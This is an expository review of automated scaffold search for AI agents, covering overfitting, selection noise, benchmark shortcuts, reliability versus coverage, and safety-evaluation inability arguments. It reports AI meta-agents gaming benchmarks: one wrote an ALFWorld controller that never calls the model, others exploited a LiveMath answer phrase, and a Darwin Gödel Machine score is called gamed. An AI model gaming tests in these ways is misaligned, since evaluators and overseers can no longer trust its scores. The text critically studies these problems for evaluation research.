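Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested such a debate with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on 250 questions. The debate scored 56.7%, while a vote among 16 answers scored 58.1% with about 30% fewer tokens. The gap could be chance, but the debate clearly did not justify its extra tokens. The same paper re-examines nine published studies with 516 multi-agent configurations. A multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the baseline was a set of sampled answers. The multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than sampled or budget-matched baselines. This average is not an estimate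 for the whole field, because six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical checks of claims about multi-agent systems. Many of the systems were also hand-designed debates.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one of those nine studies, focused on automatic design. It tested six methods, including Meta Agent Search and AFlow, with up to four models on graduate-level science questions, hard mathematics, software repair and web research. A baseline that took a vote among five answers usually matched or beat the designed systems, often for less than a tenth of their cost, including the search. The designed systems clearly won only on the mathematics questions, and only with the two strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi cautions that the baseline scores in this study are maximum values, which favours the baseline.

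Jwalapuram and colleagues also read the designs. Of 14 final AFlow workflows, seven simply ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, which is a small vote among repeated attempts. Four of those seven scored below the five-answer vote. In another system, DyLAN, the agents immediately agreed unanimously in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5, so they had nothing to discuss. Meta Agent Search's scores on the science questions often peaked early and then fell, and the researchers suspect that the peaks were lucky iterations.

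A better scaffold can still make repeated attempts more productive. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, used an automatic optimiser to improve the instructions and worked example in a single agent's prompt. On competition mathematics with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the optimised agent was more accurate per token than self-consistency, self-refine or debate with default prompts. Adding self-consistency to the optimised agent raised accuracy further, whereas the default agent stopped improving after far fewer attempts. The token counts cover only answering questions, so the compute used by the optimiser is worthwhile only if the agent answers many of them.

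Jwalapuram and colleagues also found a case in which the automatic methods missed a much better design. They wrote 588 test problems in which the solver has to find several investors' trades in long tables of stock prices, work out when each investor reached a profit target and name the winner. GPT-5 solved 57.0% with the five-answer vote, and the best automatic system gained 6 points at nearly twice the cost. The researchers then built a scaffold by hand, in which separate model calls extract the prices and do the sums for each investor, and Python code coordinates the calls and picks the winner. GPT-5 solved 96.5% with it, at about the cost of the vote. Part of the gain comes from the Python code, which the vote lacked, but a scaffold may contain such code, and Meta Agent Search writes its agents in Python. The automatic methods that learn from validation problems had only 16 of them.

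## Do the gains carry over to tasks the search did not see?

The design that scores best on only sixteen problems may have been lucky, or it may exploit something peculiar to those problems. In both cases the gain shrinks or disappears on other tasks, though luck is easier to correct for.

### Luck in picking the winner

Suppose a search produces 25 designs that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 50%. The search runs each design five times on 20 tasks, so each score rests on 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of a score is

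√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05

or five percentage points. The highest of 25 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, so the best design scores about

50% + 1.97 × 5% ≈ 60%

The search appears to have gained ten points, but a rerun of the winner would score about 50%, because the excess is selection noise. The excess grows slowly with the number of designs. With 60 designs, as in a typical Meta-Harness run, the best score would be about 62%. The excess shrinks as the number of attempts per design rises, and 400 attempts per design would reduce it from ten points to five.

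If each design always solves some tasks and always fails the others, running the same 20 tasks five times gives no more information than running them once. The standard error is then 11 points, and the best of 25 designs would score about 72%, provided the designs differ in which tasks they solve. El and colleagues found that most designs succeed on much the same questions, so selection probably inflates the best score by less than this.

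The example has the same numbers of designs, tasks and attempts as Hu and colleagues' ARC search, which also used the held-out scores to pick the winner. If all 25 agents had a true accuracy of 8.0%, the best hand-designed agent's score on the held-out questions, the luckiest would have scored about 11%. The actual winner scored 13.7%, so luck could account for perhaps half of its lead.

Scoring the winning scaffold on fresh tasks shows whether its gains carry over, but only if those tasks did not influence the choice of winner. *EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched for scaffolds for agents that navigate and handle objects in simulated environments, using half of each benchmark for the search. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, success on the held-out half rose from 66.0% to 75.3% in navigation and from 26.4% to 39.4% in manipulation. Each final figure is the best held-out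 score over ten iterations, so it contains selection noise and may come from a different scaffold than the one that did best on the search half.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

Testing on new tasks does not correct for a search that has adapted to a benchmark's quirks, because the new tasks usually share them. A team at Amazon and New York University proposed a way to measure this in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, published in October 2026.

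Let H₀ be the starting scaffold, Ĥ the scaffold the search returns and S(H) the score of a scaffold on the search set. The gain is S(Ĥ) − S(H₀). The team builds two more scaffolds for comparison. H_scale is the starting scaffold with as much compute per task as Ĥ uses, so if Ĥ makes ten times as many model calls, H_scale runs the starting scaffold ten times and combines the answers. H_neutral is Ĥ with the known shortcuts switched off and everything else left in place. The three parts of the gain are then

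T = S(H_scale) − S(H₀) (test-time scaling)

O = S(Ĥ) − S(H_neutral) (overfitting)

G = S(H_neutral) − S(H_scale) (residual)

and they add up to the whole gain. Suppose the starting scaffold scores 40% and the evolved one 80%, while H_scale scores 50% and H_neutral 60%. Extra compute then explains 10 of the 40 points, shortcuts explain 20, and 10 remain that might be a real improvement in design.

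A shortcut here is a rule that exploits how the benchmark was built instead of doing what the task requires, such as a constant answer, a lookup table or a threshold fitted to the benchmark's statistics. An AI agent looks for such rules in the scaffold's code and prompts, and a person reviews its findings and how it matches compute. The agent may miss some shortcuts, and it leaves in place any it cannot remove cleanly. The team therefore treats O as a lower bound on overfitting and G as an upper bound on real improvement. G can also contain selection noise. When the agent finds no shortcut, H_neutral is the same as Ĥ, and any luck in Ĥ's winning score counts toward G.

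The team applied the method to 25 settings, each a combination of an executor, a benchmark and a search method. The 11 executors were nine Qwen models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The three search methods were Meta-Harness, Agentic Harness Engineering and SkillOpt, which only edits a document of instructions for the model. The search improved the score by a statistically significant amount in 21 settings. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain in those settings and test-time scaling for 14%, which leaves 32% as the residual. The averages differ greatly between benchmarks:

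| Benchmark | Search tasks | Settings with a significant gain | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulator) | 50 | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 35 | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (many varied answers to open questions) | 120 | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 48 | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

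The overall figure of 54% therefore mostly reflects ALFWorld and LiveMath, which supply 13 of the 21 settings. In the other eight, overfitting averages 3% of the gain, test-time scaling 32% and the residual 65%. On CREATE, the scaffold that Meta-Harness wrote for Haiku made 20 model calls per question, and giving the starting scaffold the same compute recovered half of the gain. For one of the Qwen models, the starting scaffold with matched compute beat the evolved one.

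A gain may not carry over even when the residual is large. On SWE-bench Verified, the method attributed the whole gain to the residual for two Qwen models, but both did worse on the 50 held-out tasks with the evolved scaffold than with the starting one. They had gained only four and six tasks out of 48 on the search set, which selection noise could plausibly produce.

### A scaffold that stopped calling its model

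In ALFWorld, an agent has 50 steps to find an object in a simulated home, heat, cool or clean it if required, and put it in a specified place. The team ran Meta-Harness separately for five Qwen executors, with Opus 4.8 as the meta-agent. All five reached 100% on the search games, although the two smallest had started at zero.

For the smallest model, the scaffold grew from 66 lines of code to 503. It contains a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. It parses the task with fixed text patterns and picks every action by rule, without calling the model. Opus 4.8 wrote the program that scored 100%, and the score would be the same with any executor. The ceiling C(M) has to exclude such a scaffold for the same reason that it excludes a file of correct answers.

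The program also won 93.3% of the 120 held-out games, 95 of which had a task type or room that did not appear in the search games. No search game involved cooling anything, yet the program contains a rule that sends cooling tasks to the fridge. The team suspects that Opus 4.8 already knew the benchmark from its training. An evaluator who checked only the held-out score would have concluded that the gain generalised very well.

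People can reasonably disagree about whether this is overfitting, since food goes in the fridge outside the simulator too. The team counts it as overfitting because the rules rely on the simulator's exact wording and might fail after a small change. Either way, the result is little evidence of what the executor can do, because the executor did nothing.

LiveMath has a cruder shortcut. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct "but a stronger result can be proven", and the option with this phrase is the right answer all 21 times. Meta-Harness found this pattern and wrote code that looks for the phrase and returns that option without calling the model. SkillOpt made that option the default choice, and Agentic Harness Engineering, with Opus 4.8 as both executor and meta-agent, put the pattern into the system prompt.

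The pattern also occurs in 53 of the 124 test questions. With Meta-Harness's scaffold, the smallest Qwen model answered all 53 correctly, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall test score was 60%, about twice its score on the 71 questions where the shortcut does not work.

Held-out tests still reveal many gains that don't fully carry over. Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of 15 settings and less than half as large in eight. In four, the evolved scaffold did worse than the starting one. The team also tried choosing the winner by its score on a separate validation set, whose individual results the meta-agent never saw. This raised the average held-out score by 8.5 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8.0 on ALFWorld, but only 0.8 on LiveMath. A validation set can filter out designs that were lucky or fit only the search tasks, but not the LiveMath shortcut,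 which works on the validation questions too.

### Shortcuts that a whole benchmark shares

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, distinguish task-specific shortcuts from benchmark-wide ones. A task-specific shortcut recognises one question and opens the document that contains the answer, so it fails on held-out tasks. A benchmark-wide shortcut exploits a pattern in how the benchmark presents all its tasks, such as file names, the order of search results or the layout of documents. Held-out tasks are presented the same way, so the shortcut works on them too.

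Some adaptation to a benchmark is necessary. On a multiple-choice test, a scaffold has to learn the answer format so that the scorer can read its answers. But learning to prefer option C because the right answer is often there is a shortcut, and shuffling the options exposes it. Shuffling changes how the benchmark presents the tasks, which Zhu and colleagues call the protocol, but keeps the questions and answers the same.

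They measure how much of a scaffold's gain depends on the protocol. With S_rel as the score under the released protocol and S_b as the score under a changed one, the gain that the change destroys is

Δ_b(H) = [S_rel(H) − S_rel(H₀)] − [S_b(H) − S_b(H₀)]

Subtracting the starting scaffold's score under each protocol is necessary because a change may make the tasks harder for every scaffold. If H and H₀ both lose ten points, Δ_b is zero.

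The search method CHASE uses this measure while it runs. After each new scaffold, a second AI agent proposes protocol changes that might destroy the scaffold's gain. Software checks that each proposed change leaves the questions, answers, documents and scoring intact. If the loss recurs on fresh tasks, CHASE adds the change to an archive, and later scaffolds may lose no more than five points of gain under any archived change.

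One test used OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents, with GPT-5.6 Sol in every role. The first scaffold scored 8.2 points more than the starting one on the 49 questions used in the search. The second agent then changed only the names and nesting of the fields in the search results, and the same scaffold scored 5.1 points less than the starting one. On 24 fresh questions, the format change also lowered the scaffold's gain by 14 points.

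Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the scaffold relied on where units and notes usually appear in the documents. In 95% of cases, a line that states a unit comes directly before a table. But the change they tested did not move any text within a search result, and also moving the units and notes did not change the scaffold's average score. The experiment shows that the gain depended on the output format, but not why.

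The final CHASE scaffold did little better. It gained 4.1 points on the search questions under the released format and nothing under the changed one, a gap that the five-point tolerance allows. On 76 questions not used in the search, it scored 68.9% against 68.0% for the starting scaffold, a difference well within the noise.

The effect is much larger on Syn-Ledger, a set of synthetic accounting tasks in which Zhu and colleagues planted shortcuts that they could later remove. The scores below are from 208 held-out tasks. HarnessEvolve is a recent search method that checks each edit for task leakage and uses held-out tasks to choose the final design.

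| Scaffold | With the planted shortcuts | Without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting scaffold | 81.9% | 15.2% |
| Meta-Harness | 82.1% | 19.9% |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| CHASE | 87.2% | 38.3% |

HarnessEvolve gained 11.7 points over the starting scaffold, but only 3.0 without the shortcuts. Its held-out check could not prevent this because the held-out tasks contained the same shortcuts. The starting scaffold lost 67 points without the shortcuts, so the model was using them before the search began. Zhu and colleagues designed the shortcuts to matter, so the result shows how bad the problem can get rather than how bad it usually is.

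On 21 held-out tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.6 points to 3.8 when the formatting of the bug reports and the order of fields in tool outputs were changed. That drop is five attempts out of 105. CHASE's gain fell only from 11.4 to 10.5. These results are in the same direction as Syn-Ledger's, but the differences are too small to settle much alone.

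### Searches whose gains did carry over

Some newer methods do produce gains on held-out tasks. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) split SWE-bench Verified into 50 tasks for the search and 450 held-out tasks. They used GPT-5.4, with reasoning mode off, as both executor and meta-agent, and started from a scaffold that had only a shell.

Their method, HarnessCompass, has three parts. The first is a gate that rejects edits naming a particular task, test or file of the project under repair, and admits only rules that could apply to an unseen project. The second asks the executor, after a failure, what it found hard about using the scaffold, and keeps a complaint only if the logs support it. The third edits the code and the written guidance separately and then merges the useful changes. The team added the parts one at a time:

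| Scaffold | Search tasks (50) | Held-out tasks (450) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting scaffold | 54.0% | 51.6% |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| HarnessCompass, gate only | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| HarnessCompass, gate and feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| HarnessCompass, all three parts | 66.0% | 60.4% |

The full method gained 8.8 points on the held-out tasks, too large a gain to be luck on 450 tasks. The gain also carried over to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in the search. Its held-out score rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. The table also shows that a search score can mislead, since adding the executor's complaints raised the search score by four points but lowered the held-out score by 2.6.

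This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' held-out result, in which the evolved scaffold scored no better than the starting one. They tested Agentic Harness Engineering, which gained only 3.1 points on held-out tasks here, compared with nine on the search tasks. A 3.1-point gain would have been hard to detect on their 34 tasks.

The gate bans task-specific rules but would allow many that apply across the benchmark. All 500 tasks come from the same 12 Python projects, and 231 of them come from Django alone. Some of the held-out gain could therefore come from rules that suit these projects. When Zhu and colleagues ran HarnessCompass on OfficeQA, with a gate adapted to that benchmark, the resulting scaffold scored 64.0%, four points below the starting one. The difference is within the margin of error, and Zhu and colleagues were testing a competitor's method on a benchmark it was not built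 for.

A search can also use several benchmarks at once, which makes it less likely to favor habits that help on only one. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, used five: command-line work, general assistant tasks, the harder version of OfficeQA, bank customer service and software repair. Each supplied 60 training tasks and a separate held-out set of 29 to 100. The same model solved the tasks and edited its own scaffold, starting from 49 lines of code. In each of five iterations, it received 12 new tasks from each benchmark. The search always kept the last version that ran, rather than choosing one by score, so selection noise cannot inflate the result.

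The table gives average held-out scores over the five benchmarks, next to those of commercial scaffolds (Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models).

| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Change (95% interval) | Commercial scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) | 59.6% |
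| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) | 54.8% |

The two stronger models gained about five points each. Sol's result is an average over three separate searches, whose results differed by less than a point. Almost three quarters of Sol's gain came from the command-line benchmark, where its score rose from 66.7% to 84.7%. On the other four benchmarks, its scores changed by between −1 and +7 points.

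Xu then tested Sol's evolved scaffold on five benchmarks that the search had not used. The average score rose from 58.5% to 70.9%, but nearly all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, which tests searching a large collection of documents. The score there rose from 34% to 90%, because the starting scaffold passed the full output of every command to the model and aborted 65 tasks when the text became too long. The evolved scaffold truncates long outputs, and Sol solved 57 of those 65 tasks with it. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points and could be noise.

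The improvements that carry over in Xu's study are mostly repairs of basic faults, such as unlimited outputs and commands without a time limit. These repairs help on any task where the fault would have occurred. Commercial scaffolds already include them, which would explain why the evolved scaffolds match Codex and Claude Code. This agrees with the SWE-bench results in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, where the residual came partly from scaffolds that notified the model when an edit changed no files.

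### How a fitted scaffold distorts a safety test

An evaluator may have to run the search on one set of tasks and draw conclusions about others, perhaps because the dangerous task is too risky or too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. Results from a scaffold fitted to the first set can then overstate or understate what the model could do on the others.

The score after search can overstate the model's ability on the tested tasks. In ALFWorld, five executors with between 0.8 and 35 billion parameters all scored 100% on the search games, so the benchmark no longer distinguished a very weak model from a much stronger one. An inflated score errs on the side of caution in an inability argument, but, like the gamed score in the Darwin Gödel Machine, it is no longer a lower bound. It could lead a developer to restrict a harmless model or to spend its effort on the wrong one. Counting model calls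 would have exposed the ALFWorld controller at once. Running the same scaffold with a much weaker executor is a more general check, since a score that hardly drops probably comes from the scaffold.

A scaffold fitted to one benchmark can understate a model's ability on other tasks, which is worse for safety than overstating it. One scaffold that Meta-Harness wrote for SWE-bench Verified warns the model when its patch adds 12 or more lines or deletes eight or more, and tells it to trim the patch before submitting. The rule suits a benchmark in which most fixes are short. On a task that needs 200 new lines of code, it would make the model more likely to fail, and an evaluator might conclude that the model cannot write programs that long.

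Xu's study has two cases of this kind of damage. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its scaffold a routine that deleted old messages when the conversation grew long. In tasks that involved talking to a user, the routine also deleted the user's requests. Luna treated the resulting long, aimless runs as useless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 6% to 31%. In the second case, Xu continued Sol's search on a new benchmark, mixing in some old tasks to prevent forgetting. The last edit added a rule that made one category of the general-assistant tasks impossible, and the score on that benchmark fell from 47% to 38%. The old tasks in the mix included none from that category.

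A search rewards improvement on the tasks it runs and cannot detect losses on other tasks. An evaluator can guard against this by also running the starting scaffold and a good commercial one on the tasks that matter, alongside the scaffold the search found. For Luna, that would have raised the best score from 37% to 55%. Choosing the best of three scaffolds inflates the score somewhat, but much less than choosing the best of 25. If every scaffold had a true success rate of 50% and got 100 attempts, the best score would overstate that rate by about four points on average with three scaffolds and ten with 25.

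## Does a better scaffold extend what a model can do, or make it more reliable?

Most of the gains so far are in the success rate of a single attempt. A scaffold can raise that rate by making the model succeed more often on tasks it already solves sometimes, or by letting it solve tasks it never solved before.

Suppose a new scaffold raises the chance of solving a task from 5% to 30% per attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success changes as follows.

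| Attempts | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.0% | 30.0% | 25.0 points |
| 6 | 26.5% | 88.2% | 61.7 points |
| 64 | 96.2% | almost 100% | 3.8 points |

As the number of attempts rises, the gain from the new scaffold grows at first and then nearly disappears, because 64 attempts under the old scaffold almost always include a success. On a task with a 0% success rate under the old scaffold, extra attempts are useless, and a new scaffold helps only if it lets the model do something it could not do before, such as open a particular file.

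Reliability is the success rate per attempt (pass@1), and coverage is the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts (pass@k for a large k). *Elicitation or Expansion?*, by researchers at FuriosaAI, Yonsei University and Berkeley, measures both. It calls a gain in reliability "elicitation" (a narrower sense than AISI's) and a gain in coverage "expansion".

### Sixty-four attempts at the same question

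The team used Meta-Harness, the search in which a meta-agent, here Claude Opus 5, reads the full logs of earlier designs. Each search ran for 20 iterations, with up to two new scaffolds per iteration. The team then ran the starting scaffold and the winning scaffold 64 or 128 times on every test task. For comparison, it ran a stronger system with the starting scaffold, either a larger model from the same family or the same model with more reasoning effort.

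One search covered three classification datasets. The executor was GPT-OSS-20B, and the larger model was GPT-OSS-120B.

| Dataset and attempts | 20B, starting scaffold | 20B, evolved scaffold | 120B, starting scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LawBench (criminal charges), 1 | 18.9% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| LawBench, 64 | 53.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% |
| USPTO (chemical reactions), 1 | 6.3% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
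| USPTO, 64 | 28.0% | 32.0% | 35.0% |
| Symptom2Disease (diagnoses), 1 | 82.1% | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| Symptom2Disease, 64 | 95.8% | 94.8% | 95.8% |

On LawBench, the small model with the evolved scaffold led the larger model by 16 points on a single attempt. The larger model took the lead at 11 attempts and was four points ahead at 64. The small model's gain from replacing its starting scaffold with the evolved one shrank from 25 points to three.

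The way the two scaffolds choose examples probably explains much of this. The starting scaffold shows the model a new random set of solved cases on each attempt, so 64 attempts try 64 sets of examples. The evolved scaffold looks up relevant material for each case, so it finds useful context sooner, but random draws often find it eventually.

The starting scaffold solved 53 of the 100 LawBench test cases at least once in 64 attempts. The evolved scaffold solved 49 of those and seven others. Higher success rates on the 49 shared cases account for 21 of the 25 points gained in single-attempt score. On the seven cases that the starting scaffold never solved, the evolved one succeeded about 66% of the time on average, which adds 4.6 points. Luck cannot explain a change that large, so the evolved scaffold did extend what the model can do, though only on a few cases.

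The Symptom2Disease figures at 64 attempts are barely informative. The dataset has 22 possible diagnoses, so random guessing would name the right one at least once in 64 tries about 95% of the time. Guessing is a much smaller problem on LawBench and USPTO, where the model has to produce a set of charges or chemicals.

The classification scaffold also reduced coverage on three new datasets, scoring 6 to 11 points below the starting scaffold at 64 attempts on each. One was Banking77, where each customer message has exactly one correct category. The evolved scaffold chose its prompt by the number and length of the labels, and for Banking77 it picked one that allowed several answers, as LawBench requires. In one case, a customer needed a new card and lived in the United States. The model gave two categories, one of them correct, and the scorer marked the answer wrong.

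### Hard questions

The team also tested two benchmarks in which the model has to gather information or act. On HotpotQA's multi-document questions, the executor was Qwen3-8B and the larger model was Qwen3-32B. In AppWorld, the agent writes code to operate simulated phone and web applications. The executor was GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort, compared with the same model at high effort.

Across all tasks, the evolved scaffolds came close to or beat the stronger systems, but the results differed on the hard tasks. These are the shares of hard tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts, with ranges where the team evaluated scaffolds from two searches.

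| Hard tasks | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffolds | Stronger system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 70.7% | 70.7% to 73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld | 82.5% | 88.9% to 92.1% | 92.1% |

The percentages imply about 41 hard questions on HotpotQA and about 63 hard tasks on AppWorld. On HotpotQA, the evolved scaffolds solved at most one more question than the starting scaffold, and the larger model solved three more. On AppWorld, the evolved scaffolds solved four to six more tasks. Differences this small could partly be chance, but coverage did grow somewhat on AppWorld.

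The HotpotQA shortfall would have remained whichever scaffold the search picked. All 40 scaffolds from one search went through the same test, and on hard questions every one scored below the larger model at every number of attempts. The search had picked the scaffold with the highest single-attempt score on hard questions, but other candidates solved more of them in 128 attempts. An evaluator who cares about coverage would have to select scaffolds for it.

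The team then repeated the search, including more hard questions. The single-attempt score on hard questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model's 59.5%, but coverage stayed at 73.2%. The repeated search had made the model more reliable on questions it could already answer.

Matching a larger model is a more demanding standard than an inability argument needs. The relevant comparison for a safety test is between the same model with its old and new scaffolds. Smaller models with better scaffolds also do not always fall short of larger ones. With an evolved scaffold, GPT-OSS-20B solved 89.0% of all HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for GPT-OSS-120B with the starting scaffold.

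Some apparent gains in coverage come only from the answer format. HotpotQA's usual scorer requires an exact match, so it rejects "Marcy Playground was formed first." when the expected answer is "Marcy Playground". A model that always answers in full sentences would score zero in any number of attempts, and a scaffold that asked for short answers would seem to give it a new ability. Under the exact-match scorer, Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-8B on a single attempt. The team therefore accepted a response in its main comparisons if it contained the expected answer and a model judged it correct.

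### The page the old scaffold never found

One HotpotQA question asks about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The scaffold allows two searches, and the second should build on the results of the first. Under the starting scaffold, the model used its second search to restate the question. In 128 attempts it never retrieved the necessary abstract on George Litto, and it reported that the documents did not mention the producer.

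The evolved scaffold searched for the entity that the first round had identified. It reached the abstract in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122. The model could evidently read the page and answer the question, but the old scaffold kept leading it to the wrong pages.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, explain why more attempts do not help with some questions. An agent limited to one search cannot find the nationality of a film's director, however often it tries, unless it already knows the answer, because it has to learn the director's name before it can search for the person. They therefore measure success against both the number of attempts and the number of steps allowed in each attempt. Their experiments concern training, not scaffolds.

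Input length can set the same kind of limit. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a scaffold that stores a long prompt outside the model and lets the model work on it in pieces. The scaffold can handle inputs longer than the 272,000 tokens that fit into GPT-5 at once. Repeating a plain call would never give the model the whole text.

A large gain from a scaffold does not by itself show whether the model can solve new problems (coverage) or solves the same ones more consistently (reliability). Zhang and Khattab's *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)* tested an RLM scaffold on 500 problems made of many linked sub-problems. GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% with the scaffold, and 65.6% with the scaffold plus tips that Claude Code wrote after reading the failed runs. Without the tips, the scaffold lowered the mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%, mostly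 because the model wrote brute-force programs that crashed the coding environment. Zhang and Khattab argue that people underestimate models because they use them badly. They may be right, but without repeated attempts by GPT-5.2 alone, the 27-point gain could come from either reliability or coverage.

### When reliability turns into reach

On long tasks, the two can be hard to separate. A task of a million steps is out of reach for a model that gets 99.9% of steps right, because it has to get every step right. Moving a tower of 20 disks in the puzzle Towers of Hanoi takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the chance of making them all without a mistake is

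0.999^1,048,575 ≈ 10⁻⁴⁵⁶

so no realistic number of attempts at the whole task would succeed.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved it with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. Their scaffold gives each move to a fresh call that receives only the strategy, the current position and the last move. It samples answers until one is ahead of every other by k votes, and it discards answers that are too long or badly formatted. If each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the chance of getting all s steps right is

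(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the probability of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. In the actual run, the scaffold also used a margin of three votes and made no errors.

The model had a lot of help in this experiment, since the prompt contained the strategy and the researchers knew in advance how to split the task into steps. A short ordinary program can also solve the puzzle without a model. The method needs errors to be mostly independent, because a vote cannot correct a mistake the model makes nearly every time. Still, the experiment shows that a scaffold can raise the success rate on a whole task from practically zero to near certainty just by making each step more reliable.

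### What a scaffold can compute

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) prove in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that, under certain assumptions, some scaffolds add computing power that the model alone lacks. In their example, the task is to find a route on a map of one-way streets, and the model only has to answer whether a street leads directly from one place to another. The scaffold runs breadth-first search. It keeps a list of the places it has reached, uses the model's answers to find new places that can be reached directly from them, and stops when it finds no more. On a map with N places, it asks at most N² questions, and its memory grows in proportion to N.

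Without the scaffold, a model has to read the whole map and say whether a route exists. Gai and colleagues consider models with a fixed number of layers, a size that grows at most polynomially with the input size n, limited numerical precision and a chain of thought whose length grows only with the logarithm of n. If a widely believed but unproven conjecture holds, no such model can answer correctly for every map.

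The conjecture, NL ⊄ TC⁰, is that some problems in the class NL are outside the class TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, and earlier work showed that fixed-depth models of this kind can do no more than these circuits. NL contains the problems that an idealised machine able to guess can solve with very little memory, and finding a route is among the hardest of them. If the conjecture is true, the circuits cannot find routes on all maps, so the models cannot either.

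A short chain of thought does not change this because there are too few possible chains. A chain of 3·log₂ n symbols, each with two possible values, can take only 2^(3·log₂ n) = n³ forms, and a circuit can check them all in parallel with two extra layers.

Extra attempts would not get around a limit of this kind, as Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) show in *Let Me Think!* for a similar problem on maps of two-way streets. Under a related conjecture, a majority vote over many chains of fixed length does hardly better than a coin toss as maps grow, while one sufficiently long chain solves the problem. In a simplified version of their model, there are two separate paths, each 100 steps long, and the task is to say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as the starting point. A method that may look up the neighbours of only 49 places is right exactly half the time, and combining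 many such attempts does not help. A method that may look up 99 is always right.

The theorem has limited application to current models. A chain of thought whose length grows polynomially with the size of the map can carry out the breadth-first search, and reasoning models now write very long chains. The theorem also concerns maps that grow without bound, so a model may well find the route on any particular map. The model in this scaffold only looks up streets, and the scaffold's code supplies the search algorithm. That doesn't matter to someone who just wants the route, but it makes the result weak evidence about the model's own reasoning.

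Gai and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this reading. They trained small models to write out the first steps of a 20-step arithmetic calculation, then tested each with and without a scaffold that samples 16 candidates for every step and checks them. The scaffold helped greatly when the model had learned only a few steps, but a model that wrote 19 or 20 steps did as well without it. The checker compared each candidate with the true calculation, so the scaffold in effect had access to the answers. With Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics, a tree of 85 model calls reached 43.6%, and a single call about 31%. Gai and colleagues did not compare the tree with 85 separate attempts, so the test cannot show whether it solved problems that repeated attempts would have missed.

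When a strong model writes the scaffold, part of the gain may come from that model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports 72 runs in which various models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4 mini. The average gain was 27.5 points, and the best scaffold raised the score from 48.9% to 91.2%. The builder's ability and reasoning effort mattered more than the platform it worked on. In *ReCreate* (2026), scaffolds that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for GPT-5 mini beat hand-designed ones, but those that GPT-5 mini wrote for itself did not in most domains. The small coverage gains on LawBench and HotpotQA are therefore more telling, because Opus 5 designed the scaffolds there.

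### What this means for an inability argument

If better scaffolds mostly add reliability, an evaluator can learn much of what a model can do by running it many times with the starting scaffold, without searching for a better one. On LawBench, GPT-OSS-20B scored 19% with one attempt under the starting scaffold and 53% with 64 attempts, close to the 56% it reached with 64 attempts under the evolved scaffold. This approach requires a scorer that recognises a success and tasks that a lucky guess cannot solve.

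Reliability still matters if a misuser gets only one chance, for example because a failed attempt would alert the target. In that case, the relevant measure is the model's single-attempt score with the best available scaffold, which evaluators can't determine by running repeated attempts with a simple one.

If a better scaffold lets a model do new tasks, repeated attempts under a weaker scaffold won't show that it can do them. After 128 independent attempts with no success, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 2.3%, but only under the scaffold used. On the *Blow Out* question, 0 of 128 attempts succeeded under one scaffold and 122 of 128 under another.

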